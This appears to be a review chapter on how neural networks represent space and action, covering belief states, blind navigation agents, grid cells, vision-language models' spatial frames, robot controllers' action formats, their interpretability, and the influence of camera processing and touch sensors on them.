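*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B using web text with no planted hidden variable. Levinson grouped related sparse autoencoder features and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Thirteen groups qualified. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, which was not true of three groups assembled at random. Only one of the five also responded well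 when Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner. Its corners seemed to correspond to grammatical person, such as "I" and "they". But its predictive advantage held only near the corners and vanished in the middle, where the model would be uncertain and a true belief state should help most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and confirming them would require natural text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

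## Navigation networks: maps and grid cells

The networks in the belief-state experiments had no influence on which symbol they received next. An agent that moves partly chooses its input, since what it senses depends on where it goes. It also has to relate a goal at a fixed location to actions, such as turning left, whose results depend on which way it is facing.

### Finding a goal without sight

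Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to cross unfamiliar virtual copies of real houses without vision, hearing or touch. In each episode the agent received a goal, such as a point five metres north and two metres west of where it started. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

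The agent's only sensor measured how its position and heading changed at each step. Software added up these changes and gave the network its current position and heading relative to the start, without noise, so the agent did not have to learn path integration (tracking its position by adding up its movements). The network also received the goal's position in the same coordinates, the agent's previous action and a signal that the goal was near. It received no information about walls or furniture. The network was an LSTM with a memory of 3,072 numbers and no map-like parts, and its reward depended only on approaching and reaching the goal.

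In houses they had not trained in, the blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, reached it in 94.0%. But the blind agents took longer routes. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, counting failures as zero. The blind agents scored 62.9% and the sighted one 83.0%. A hand-written program that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even with hints about which way to turn.

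The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls. They had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when a forward step moved them less than usual. A linear probe on the memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

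### What the memory contains

To test whether the memory contains a map, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second blind agent, which they trained to repeat the first agent's journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, 13 points higher than that of control agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. Comparing it with the first agent's 62.9% would exaggerate the value of the memory, partly because the researchers had to leave out episodes in which the first agent failed. The memory was just as useful for the journey back from the goal to the start.

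The second agent saved distance mostly by skipping the first agent's detours, but it also crossed some floor that the first agent had never touched. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory supports inferences about unvisited space, such as whether the agent can cut across a room. However, these distances are only a little more than one or two forward steps.

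The researchers then trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. The plans averaged 32.5% on a measure of overlap where 100% is a perfect match, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. The drawing network had also learnt what houses usually look like, so when an agent had walked along one wall, the plan often included a second wall parallel to it. This knowledge does not explain the difference in scores, because the network could also use it when drawing from the untrained agent's memory.

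The agents forget much of what turned out not to help them reach the goal. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 episodes by hand and found that 62% of them contained at least one excursion, a part of the path that roughly forms a loop. The average excursion took 101 steps. They then trained a network to recover the agent's past positions from its memory, and it made larger errors for positions on excursions than for the rest of the route. This forgetting partly explains the shortcuts, since the second agent cannot use the memory to repeat a detour that is missing from it.

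### Egocentric and allocentric parts

The collision signal is egocentric, because it describes what has just happened to the agent's body, wherever that was. The floor plan is allocentric, since it locates free space relative to the house. Wijmans and colleagues use the word only for the decoded plan, and the plan's frame does not settle how the memory itself is organised. The agent always knows its position (x, y) and heading θ, so if it remembers a wall d metres straight ahead, the wall's place in the start's coordinates is

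(x + d cos θ, y + d sin θ)

A flexible decoder could itself produce an allocentric plan from an egocentric memory. The network that recovered past positions mixed the two frames. It gave each position as a displacement from the agent's current location, but along axes fixed at the start.

The memory transplant is somewhat better evidence for an allocentric code. The second agent began the outward journey at the start with a memory formed at the goal, so "two metres ahead of me" would have referred to a different place. But the researchers trained the second agent to use these memories, and it could have learnt to correct for the change of position.

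In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single building, with coordinates that stayed the same between episodes instead of resetting. These agents learnt nearly the shortest route to every goal and did not follow walls, but they never reached the goal in a new building. Fixed coordinates let an agent associate each pair of numbers with a particular spot, which it cannot do when the coordinates reset every episode. The experiment also changed the number of buildings, so it does not isolate the effect of the coordinates. The researchers did not examine whether the single-building agents' memory contained a map.

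Richer sensors did not clearly produce a better map. For agents with a depth camera, floor plans from the trained agent's memory scored lower than those from an untrained agent's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a sighted agent can solve the task without a detailed map because it can look at the room again when needed. This is plausible, but the sighted agent also had a different network and trained in different houses.

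### Grid cells and the form of the target

Animals' brains contain neurons that seem suited to such maps. These include place cells, to which Gurnee and colleagues compared the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and grid cells. A grid cell is active when the animal is at any of many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor, with each spot's six nearest neighbours forming a hexagon. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module share a spacing and orientation. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

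Two reports from 2018 suggested that networks develop such units when they learn path integration. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to track their position in a two-dimensional arena from their velocity. Some units became active at locations that formed a grid, others along the arena's borders or in parallel bands. Neuroscientists have observed all of these types in animals. Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger network and used them to help an agent navigate. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about why grid cells exist, Cueva and Wei's grids were often square instead of hexagonal. The review notes doubts about whether Banino and colleagues' units are any more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

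In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal's position in an arena 2.2 metres square, given its starting position and its velocity at each step. They varied the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, random starting weights and, most importantly, the form in which the network had to report position. A network passed as a path integrator if its error was below 10 centimetres, and counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold on a standard measure of gridness. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have favoured the earlier claims.

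Most networks learnt to track position, but few developed grid cells. Whether a network developed them depended on the output it was trained to produce.

| Target for each position | Grids |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates, x and y | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Many units, each most active near its own spot (Gaussian bumps) | No |
| Narrow bump minus broad bump of freely chosen height | Rarely |
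| Narrow bump minus broad bump, each normalised | Yes, with suitable widths |
| As above, but with several spots per unit and a range of widths | No |

The last kind of target is closest to real place cells, which differ in width and often have more than one spot. Networks trained on it tracked their position as accurately as networks trained on the other targets.

### Why subtracting a bump matters

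Schaeffer and colleagues explain the role of the target with a theory from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. In simplified terms, training strengthens whichever spatial wavelength is most prominent in the correlations between target units. A bump of height α and width σ contains waves in proportion to

ασ² exp(−σ²k²/2)

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to an infinitely long wave, so simple bumps do not favour a repeating pattern. If each bump is normalised so that its total is 1, then α is proportional to 1/σ², and subtracting a broad bump of width b from a narrow one of width a leaves

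exp(−a²k²/2) − exp(−b²k²/2)

The two terms cancel at k = 0, and the difference is largest where

k² = 2 ln(b²/a²) / (b² − a²)

For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, k is about 8.0 per metre, which corresponds to a wavelength of 0.78 metres. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. If the two bumps instead have equal heights, the broad one has four times the total of the narrow one. The terms no longer cancel at k = 0, where their difference has its largest magnitude, so the theory predicts no grid.

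Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers had described targets with bumps of equal height, but their code used normalised ones. When they trained networks on the targets as described, no grids appeared. They also found that the spacing of the grids grew with the width of the target bumps and that nearly every network had only one module. The spacing therefore results from the experimenters' choice of bump width and is not a prediction about the brain.

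The calculation covers only an unbounded arena and a simplified network, and it does not explain why hexagonal grids form rather than stripes or squares of the same wavelength. To explain this, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues add the requirement that activity cannot be negative. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they report that networks trained on path integration under this constraint develop hexagonal grids and fit recordings from neurons better than hand-designed models do.

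### Sorscher and colleagues' reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, reject the claim that the result is fragile. They argue that hexagonal grids emerge robustly, but only where their theory predicts them. On this view, the thousands of networks without grids are not evidence against the result, because most of them had targets for which the theory predicts no grids.

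The reply is persuasive for coordinates and simple bumps, but less so for another of Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. They trained 1,086 networks on unnormalised differences of bumps whose heights lay within the range the theory allows, and only one did better than the networks with normalised targets. Two networks with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did poorly. They take this to mean that the theory's condition may be necessary for grids but is not sufficient. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) conclude that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. In the same year, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* restated the group's view that researchers insert the grids through mechanisms unrelated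 to path integration.

Both groups accept that path integration can succeed without grids and that the target affects whether grids form. They disagree about whether a target that favours grids is a reasonable model of what the brain computes or a way of building the expected result into the experiment. That disagreement matters a great deal for neuroscience, but the shared finding is enough to show that interfaces can shape representations, because Schaeffer and colleagues changed the output format while giving the networks the same velocity signals and the same position to track.

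The 2026 review explains grid cells by two requirements, efficient coding of position and path integration. Efficient coding can produce hexagonal grids by itself, but the grids of different units then point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. The review is more favourable to path integration than Schaeffer and colleagues are, and regards an efficient code that also supports path integration as sufficient for grid cells. It acknowledges that some models have modules by design. Whittington and colleagues, for instance, found several hexagonal modules in a network they had already divided into modules.

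Researchers can also encourage grids from the input side. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity signal so that a small movement in any direction changes the network's position vector by a proportional amount. If v(x) is the vector for position x, the condition is approximately

|v(x + δ) − v(x)| = s|δ|

for every small displacement δ, with the same constant s in all directions. Hexagonal patterns emerged in several kinds of recurrent network, and the experiments indicate that the rescaling was crucial. This is again a deliberate constraint, so it does not show that velocity signals produce grids on their own.

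### Learning space from the effects of movement

All of these networks receive coordinates or velocities, which already describe space. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) gave two simulated agents only motor settings and raw sensor readings. Each agent had a fixed base and a movable sensor. One moved its sensor in a small grid world, and the other was a three-jointed arm that moved a 16-by-16-pixel camera around a room of random objects.

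A network turned each motor setting into a short code, usually three numbers. It then had to predict the next sensor reading from the current reading and the codes for the current and next motor settings. The network was never given the sensor's position during training. The researchers asked whether the codes would still come to resemble the sensor's position relative to the base.

They had reason to expect this from an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who pointed out that a movement of an object can be compensated by a movement of the observer, while a change of colour cannot. If s(p, e) is the reading at sensor position p when the room is at position e, then

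s(p, e + δ) = s(p − δ, e)

so shifting the room has the same effect on the reading as shifting the sensor by the same amount the other way. Suppose the room moves 10 centimetres to the right. The agent can get its earlier readings back by moving its sensor 10 centimetres to the right as well, which requires different motor settings. A network that gives equal sensor movements equal steps in its code can use what it learnt before the room moved.

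To test this, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz varied the timing of the surroundings' movements. They kept the agent, network and training objective the same and repeated each condition 50 times. The results for the grid world were as follows.

| When the surroundings moved | Neighbouring positions had similar codes | Equal movements gave equal steps in the code |
|---|---|---|
| During each movement of the sensor | No | No |
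| Never | Yes | Only roughly |
| Between movements of the sensor | Yes | Yes |

In the first condition, the surroundings changed unpredictably while the sensor moved, so the agent could not predict its next reading and its codes were arbitrary. In a static world, the network learned which positions are close together, but its code could stretch some regions and squeeze others. The code became regular only when the agent also experienced the same surroundings from a shifted base. Because prediction does not determine overall stretching and skewing, the researchers allowed for both when they compared the codes with true positions.

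The arm gave similar results with two exceptions. First, even when the room moved during each movement, the codes captured some of the layout, because the walls limited what the camera could see from each position. For example, the camera never saw the far left of the room when the arm was stretched to the right. Second, two distant positions in the static room sometimes looked alike, and the network then gave them similar codes. Moving the room between transitions removed this ambiguity.

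The comparison tests the relation between movement and sensation under controlled conditions, and to that extent it supports the sensorimotor view of perception. As with Held and Hein's kittens, movement alone was not enough, and the sensory changes had to depend consistently on it. The resulting code is egocentric because it locates the sensor relative to the agent's base. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz leave an allocentric code, which would also locate external objects, to later work.

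### "Behind the car" in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, mostly learn about space from photographs and text produced by people. Each picture shows the camera's point of view, but a question about it may assume a different one. For example, the same ball can be behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the viewpoint of a woman in the scene, and to the right of the car from the car's own viewpoint.

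Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, built a test called COMFORT to find out which of these frames models assume. They rendered scenes in which a ball moves round an object in steps of 10 degrees, and asked nine models whether it was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the object. They compared the probability of "yes" with an ideal curve,

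(1 + cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the ball's actual direction and the direction named in the question. The curve is 1 when the ball lies exactly in the named direction, one half when it lies at right angles to it, and 0 on the opposite side. Each frame of reference implies different angles, so the frame with the smallest error is the one that the model's answers fit best.

When the question did not specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models clearly favoured the camera's. GPT-4o's average error was 35.1 from the camera's viewpoint, 50.9 from the object's and 51.3 from the woman's. But for "behind", its answers fitted the other two viewpoints slightly better than the camera's. The three models without a preference belonged to the BLIP family, which also had trouble identifying the objects in the picture.

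Naming a viewpoint in the question hardly helped. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when the question named the camera's viewpoint, but averaged only about 51% for the other two viewpoints, where guessing gives 50%. Two of the smaller models scored exactly 47.2% for every viewpoint, which is what a model would score by always answering "yes", since "yes" is correct for 17 of the 36 ball positions whichever direction the question asks about.

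All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The scores also measure the models' answers rather than their internal representations. A model could encode the car's orientation correctly and still fail to use it when asked for the car's viewpoint, much as language models can encode a letter count and still give the wrong number.

The preference for the camera's frame could come from the picture, which is itself egocentric, or from English speakers' tendency to describe scenes from their own viewpoint. The English questions cannot separate these two sources. Lee and colleagues' comparison of languages helps with the related question of which side of an object counts as its front when speakers describe a scene from their own viewpoint. English speakers usually call the near side the front and keep their own left and right. Tamil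 speakers also call the near side the front but swap left and right, as if the object were a person facing them. Hausa speakers usually call the far side the front and keep their own left and right.

The researchers asked GPT-4o machine-translated questions in 109 languages about the pictures of cars, chairs and other objects with a clear front. The questions did not specify a viewpoint. The table shows GPT-4o's average error under each convention, applied from the camera's viewpoint.

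| Language | English convention | Tamil convention | Hausa convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o's answers matched the English convention best in all three languages. The most likely reason is the large share of English in the training text, although the translated questions may also have sounded unnatural to speakers of the other languages. The camera's viewpoint alone cannot explain the result, because the pictures were the same and all three conventions start from that viewpoint.

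## Robot controllers built from vision-language models

Developers can turn a vision-language model into a robot controller by training it further on recordings of robots at work. The result, a vision-language-action model, receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin" and usually the current state of the robot's joints. It outputs the robot's next movements. Developers hope it will keep the original model's knowledge of objects and words, which comes from far more varied data than any robot recordings. Movements are described by real numbers, such as joint angles or gripper positions, and a model that outputs text tokens has no obvious way to express them.

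### Three formats for movements

Most of these models predict a chunk of future movements at once, often one second's worth. In the simplest format, each number in the chunk becomes one token. The software divides the range of each movement value in the training data into equal bins, usually 256, and assigns a token to each bin (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025, *FAST*). RT-2 and OpenVLA, two early vision-language-action models, use this format. Developers typically reassign the least-used tokens in the vocabulary to these bins, so the network needs no new parts.

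Suppose a gripper moves forward over eight time steps. On a scale where the training data run from −1 to 1, its positions are

0.00, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80

Each bin is 2/256 ≈ 0.0078 wide. Numbering the bins from 0 gives the tokens

128, 134, 147, 166, 192, 211, 224, 230

FAST, the tokeniser that Pertsch and colleagues propose, compresses the movement first. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to rewrite the sequence as a sum of waves. With one common scaling, the strengths of the waves for a sequence a₀, a₁, … of H steps are

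C₀ = (1/√H) Σ aₜ and Cₖ = √(2/H) Σ aₜ cos(πk(2t + 1)/2H)

For the gripper, C₀ is 1.13, C₁ is −0.84, and none of the other six exceeds 0.04 in size. FAST multiplies these strengths by 10 and rounds them, which leaves

11, −8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The first number gives the average position and the second the overall forward movement. Byte-pair encoding then merges common combinations, as it does for text, so the six zeros might become a single token. Decoding the other two numbers recovers every position to within 0.04. When a robot has several movement values, FAST lists the slowest waves for all of them before the faster ones.

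The saving is greatest for robots that receive many commands per second. The table shows the average number of tokens for one second of movement.

| Recordings | Movement values | Steps per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

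According to *ActionPiece* (2026), several later tokenisers learn the compression from data instead of using fixed waves.

The third format avoids tokens. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller network called an action expert, which reads the main network's activations and outputs real numbers. It learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a true movement a with random noise ω,

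a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

and the expert learns to predict ω − a from the mixture. To produce a movement, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in ten small steps. If the noise is −0.3 and the right value is 0.5, a perfect expert predicts −0.8, and each step adds 0.08. π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to produce one second of movement this way. The version with FAST takes about 750, because the full network has to generate 30 to 60 tokens one after another.

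### Evidence that the format matters

Bins are a poor training target for fast control because consecutive values are almost the same. If the gripper's movement had 80 steps instead of eight, each bin number would differ from the previous one by little more than one on average, and a model could score well by repeating its last token. Pertsch and colleagues showed this with a small transformer that had to predict a smooth curve through four given points. They sampled the same curves at between 25 and 800 steps. With bins, the error rose steeply with the sampling rate until the model merely repeated the first value, whereas with the cosine transform the error stayed low at every rate.

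When trained on the same robot recordings, the same vision-language model made no progress at clearing a table or folding T-shirts with the binning tokeniser, but learnt both tasks with FAST. FAST also greatly improved OpenVLA's performance at folding. Only the action format and sequence length differed in these comparisons, but they measured the robot's performance, not the model's representations.

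The format should affect the representations too. A model that emits bins can start with the first time step before working out the rest, whereas a model that emits the slowest waves first has to work out the rough shape of the whole second of movement before its first token. In the addition networks of Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, a similar difference in output determined which digits a probe could read at the equals sign. By analogy, a probe at the start of the output should recover more about the end of the movement from a model with FAST than from one with bins, but Pertsch and colleagues did not train any probes.

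The original π0 outputs continuous movements. The FAST version performed about as well after full training and needed a fifth of the computing time. It also followed instructions more closely on tasks from the DROID dataset. The two versions differ in more than their output format, since the original has an additional network with its own training objective.

### What action training does to inherited knowledge

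An action expert starts with random weights, and during training its errors also change the weights of the main network. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, suspected that this damages what the main network had learned before. In their method, the expert takes the main network's activations as input, but its errors cannot change that network's weights. The main network learns about movement by predicting the same movements, encoded as FAST tokens, and it continues to train on captions, questions about pictures and similar data. Only the expert produces movements when the robot is running.

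They compared this recipe with several variants, mainly on clearing a table and on putting named items into a kitchen drawer.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Main network frozen | 0% performance |
| Expert's errors change the main network | Poorer at following instructions in the drawer task, but good at clearing a table |
| Main network predicts bins instead of FAST tokens | Worse than with FAST, better than with continuous movements alone |
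| Original π0 (continuous movements alone, robot data only) | Often ignored instructions; needed 7.5 times as many training steps for similar performance |

Replacing FAST tokens with bins isolates the effect of the action format. The expert's continuous output controls the robot in both versions, so only the main network's training target differs. The target therefore affects how useful the main network's activations are to the expert. The comparison with π0 is less informative about the format because it also changes the path of the errors and the training data.

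Driess and colleagues attribute the loss of instruction-following to interference from the untrained expert. Their results fit this explanation, but they observed only the robots' behaviour. The benefit also varied between tests. On DROID tasks, the new recipe scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09. The failure of the frozen network is clearer evidence that the representations inherited from pictures and text lack something control requires, so action training has to change them.

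*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) measured what a vision-language model loses when it is turned into a robot controller, by comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model OpenVLA is based on. In a simulated scene with several boards, OpenVLA had to place a carrot on the board that matched a concept in the instruction, such as a "yield" sign. Prismatic was shown a picture of the scene and had to say whether the matching board was there and, if so, where.

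| Concept | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Direction of an arrow | 47% | 26% |
| Weather symbol | 61% | 32% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

Kachaev and colleagues conclude that the model loses concepts missing from robot recordings and retains colour because it is useful for handling objects. The pattern supports this conclusion, but the two models answered in different ways, so OpenVLA may still recognise a weather symbol without having learnt to connect it with a place to put a carrot.

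The paper's evidence from inside the models is weaker. In two-dimensional plots, activations for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" formed separate clusters in Prismatic and overlapped in OpenVLA, but such plots can distort distances. Linear probes trained to recognise 100 classes of ImageNet pictures were 79.9% accurate on the published OpenVLA and 77.5% accurate after the model was trained further on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. The published model had already been trained to output actions, so this small drop does not measure the loss relative to Prismatic.

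Adding a penalty during that further training to keep the model's image activations close to those of a separate, frozen image model raised the probes' accuracy to 82.1%. It also raised success with unfamiliar objects from 49% to 61%, but on the board test it helped only with colour and shape. Freezing OpenVLA's own image encoder reduced success to 5% or less in every test, a result much like that of Driess and colleagues' frozen network.

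*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found less sign of damage when it examined single neurons in π0 and in PaliGemma, the vision-language model whose weights π0 inherits. Each feedforward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active, and comparing this vector with the model's output vectors shows which tokens the neuron promotes. The researchers took ten random neurons from each layer and checked whether at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens shared a theme, such as computer keyboards. About as many neurons passed in π0 as in PaliGemma. The two findings are compatible, because a neuron can still promote weather words even if pictures of weather symbols no longer activate it.

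### Objects, movements or remembered places

Häon and colleagues also used these neurons to steer robots. They picked groups of neurons whose top tokens concerned speed or height and held their activity at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper travelled about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones. They repeated the test on a physical arm controlled by a version of π0 that uses FAST. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, but the "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. The "high", "fast" and randomly chosen neurons made little difference. Adding the corresponding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering with the neurons.

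The model therefore has directions that concern its own motion, and they keep some connection to the words that PaliGemma associated with them. It learnt this connection without being told what the action tokens do. Before the physical tests, though, the researchers trained the model on unlabelled demonstrations at varying heights and speeds, so the steering selected among behaviours that the model had recently practised.

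Establishing whether a controller also represents objects is harder. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, point out that an object usually stands in the same place throughout common training sets, so a feature that seems to represent a soup tin may instead represent the tin's location. To test for this, they recorded a model's activations during one task and substituted them during another task in a different scene. The robot should look for the right object in the new scene if the model represents the task, but repeat the old path if the model represents a path.

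π0.5, a successor of π0, repeated the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rates were much lower for two other models, 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. The measure counts whether movements are closer to the old task or the new one, so about 50% means no clear preference. On a physical arm, the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres away from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper at the old position, on empty air or on whatever other block was there.

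Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode absolute positions in the workspace, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They replaced the activations in two late layers of the action expert, at every output position. Activations so close to the output probably determine the movement almost by themselves, so replacing them reveals little about whether earlier layers represent the object. The experiment also does not settle whether the encoding is allocentric (relative to the workspace rather than the robot's body), because an arm that always starts in the same pose would reach the same spot by repeating displacements relative to its own body.

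The controllers' ordinary behaviour is better evidence that they rely on remembered places. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that slightly shifted the objects in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA and π0 then had a 0% success rate, and π0.5 reached at most 38%. Models can also succeed without using the instruction. When the instruction was empty, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous output, still completed 96% of the tasks in one part of LIBERO, but only 12% in another. Linear probes could decode the instruction from the activations of every model tested, but the instruction had little effect on most of the models' behaviour when the scene alone revealed the task.

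Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on these models and identified 79 concepts, covering motions, objects and spatial relations. They scored each feature by how much more active it was in tasks involving the concept than in other tasks. This method cannot distinguish a feature for soup from one for the tasks that contain soup. They cite work by Swann and colleagues in which such features changed which object π0.5 picked up without an instruction. That work used the DROID set-up, whose recordings come from many settings, so the confusion between object and place may be less serious there.

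A robot can fail even when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its model's activations accurately. In π0.5, the researchers averaged the activations over the 50 output positions before passing them through a sparse autoencoder. The reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from grasping it. In the original OpenVLA, inserting a sparse autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced the success rate to zero. Grant and colleagues explain that a small error can push the output into the wrong bin. This is plausible, but comparing OpenVLA with other models would not isolate the effect of the output format, because the models also differ in other ways.

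None of this shows that features transfer between robot bodies. Häon and colleagues had to train π0 on recordings from their own arm before it could do the tasks, and they did not test the same neurons on a second robot. They warn that the meaning of a neuron's vector can shift between models and tasks. The same bin can also stand for different movements, because its size depends on the range of movement in the training data. When Häon and colleagues compared π0 before and after training on DROID, nearly all of the largest changes in the neurons' favoured tokens involved action tokens, and ordinary words changed little. Directions linked to words may therefore transfer more easily than directions linked to particular movements, but this is untested.

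The FAST format does carry over to new robots. Pertsch and colleagues trained one version of the tokeniser on a million movements from many kinds of robot, and it at least halved the number of tokens on recordings from robots it was not trained on. That result is about how well the tokeniser compresses movements, not what a controller learns from them.

### Exposure, noise and colour

Robot controllers build on image encoders, which retain traces of camera settings. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the processing between the camera sensor and the controller affects a robot's success. It varied one processing step at a time while keeping the scene, the task and the robot's state the same.

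Exposure affected the controllers most. They worked well only within a limited range around the usual setting and failed when images were much too dark or too bright. They tolerated mild noise, but their performance fell quickly beyond that. Very low or very high contrast also caused failures. Colour changes did less harm to controllers whose training had included altered colours. Reducing the brightness levels per colour channel had little effect until only four were left. These tests isolate the effect of camera processing, but only on controllers that were already trained.

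The researchers then trained a small program, also called RawVLA, to adjust exposure, colour and contrast for a controller whose weights stayed fixed. The program learnt mainly from the errors in the controller's movements. The table shows the success of π0.5 on LIBERO.

| Lighting | Standard processing | RawVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark | 3.6% | 38.7% |
| Dark | 59.6% | 89.2% |
| Normal | 96.8% | 96.1% |
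| Too bright | 76.0% | 81.5% |
| Extremely bright | 21.8% | 66.7% |

In dim light, two physical robot arms succeeded in 66.5% of attempts with RawVLA and in none with the standard processing. Since the controller did not change, much of the information it needed must still have been present in the sensor data, in a form it could not use. RawVLA also merges six successive frames to reduce noise, which gives it more information than a single dark picture contains. The standard processing used constant settings, and a camera that adapts to the light might have done better.

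### Mirrored images and touch

Some robots combine a camera with touch sensors, and a model that learns from both may rely on how the sensors are arranged. In *What to Attend, What to Keep*, Shahidzadeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a gripper with a camera at the wrist and a touch sensor on each of its two fingertips. Each touch sensor produces an image of how its surface deforms. Their model estimates how far a skill, such as screwing a cap onto a bottle, has progressed, but does not control a robot.

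After training, they mirrored the camera picture and both touch images but left each touch image in its original input slot. A contact on the left finger then appeared on the right in the camera picture, while the signal still arrived through the left finger's slot. They also tested the model with the two touch images swapped between slots to match the mirrored picture. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

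| Input | Capping a bottle | Replacing a light bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Mirrored | 68.4 | 8.9 |
| Mirrored, touch inputs exchanged | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Touch images blacked out | 63.4 | 17.8 |

For the bottle, a mismatch between picture and touch reduced performance about as much as removing touch, and swapping the touch inputs recovered most of the loss. The model had evidently learnt which touch input belongs to which side of the picture. The remaining error may arise because a mirrored recording isn't physically equivalent to a real one. For example, the cap appears to turn the wrong way.

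Swapping the touch inputs did not help with the light bulb. Shahidzadeh and colleagues suggest that both fingers feel the rising resistance as the bulb tightens, so it matters less which sensor the signal comes from. The learnt pairing seems to depend on the task as well as the position of the sensors. All the recordings came from one type of gripper, and the researchers did not train a second model with the touch inputs swapped from the start. Such a model would probably learn the opposite pairing just as well, since the order of the inputs is arbitrary.

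## How far vision and language models agree

A vision model receives a photograph as a grid of patches, while a language model receives the photograph's caption through a tokeniser. Developers usually train the two models separately. If the interface strongly influences how a model arranges information, the two should arrange the same scene differently. A widely discussed hypothesis predicts that sufficiently capable models will instead arrange it similarly. Comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the interface, because the models also differ in training data and objective, but it does show how much they agree despite all these differences.

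### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

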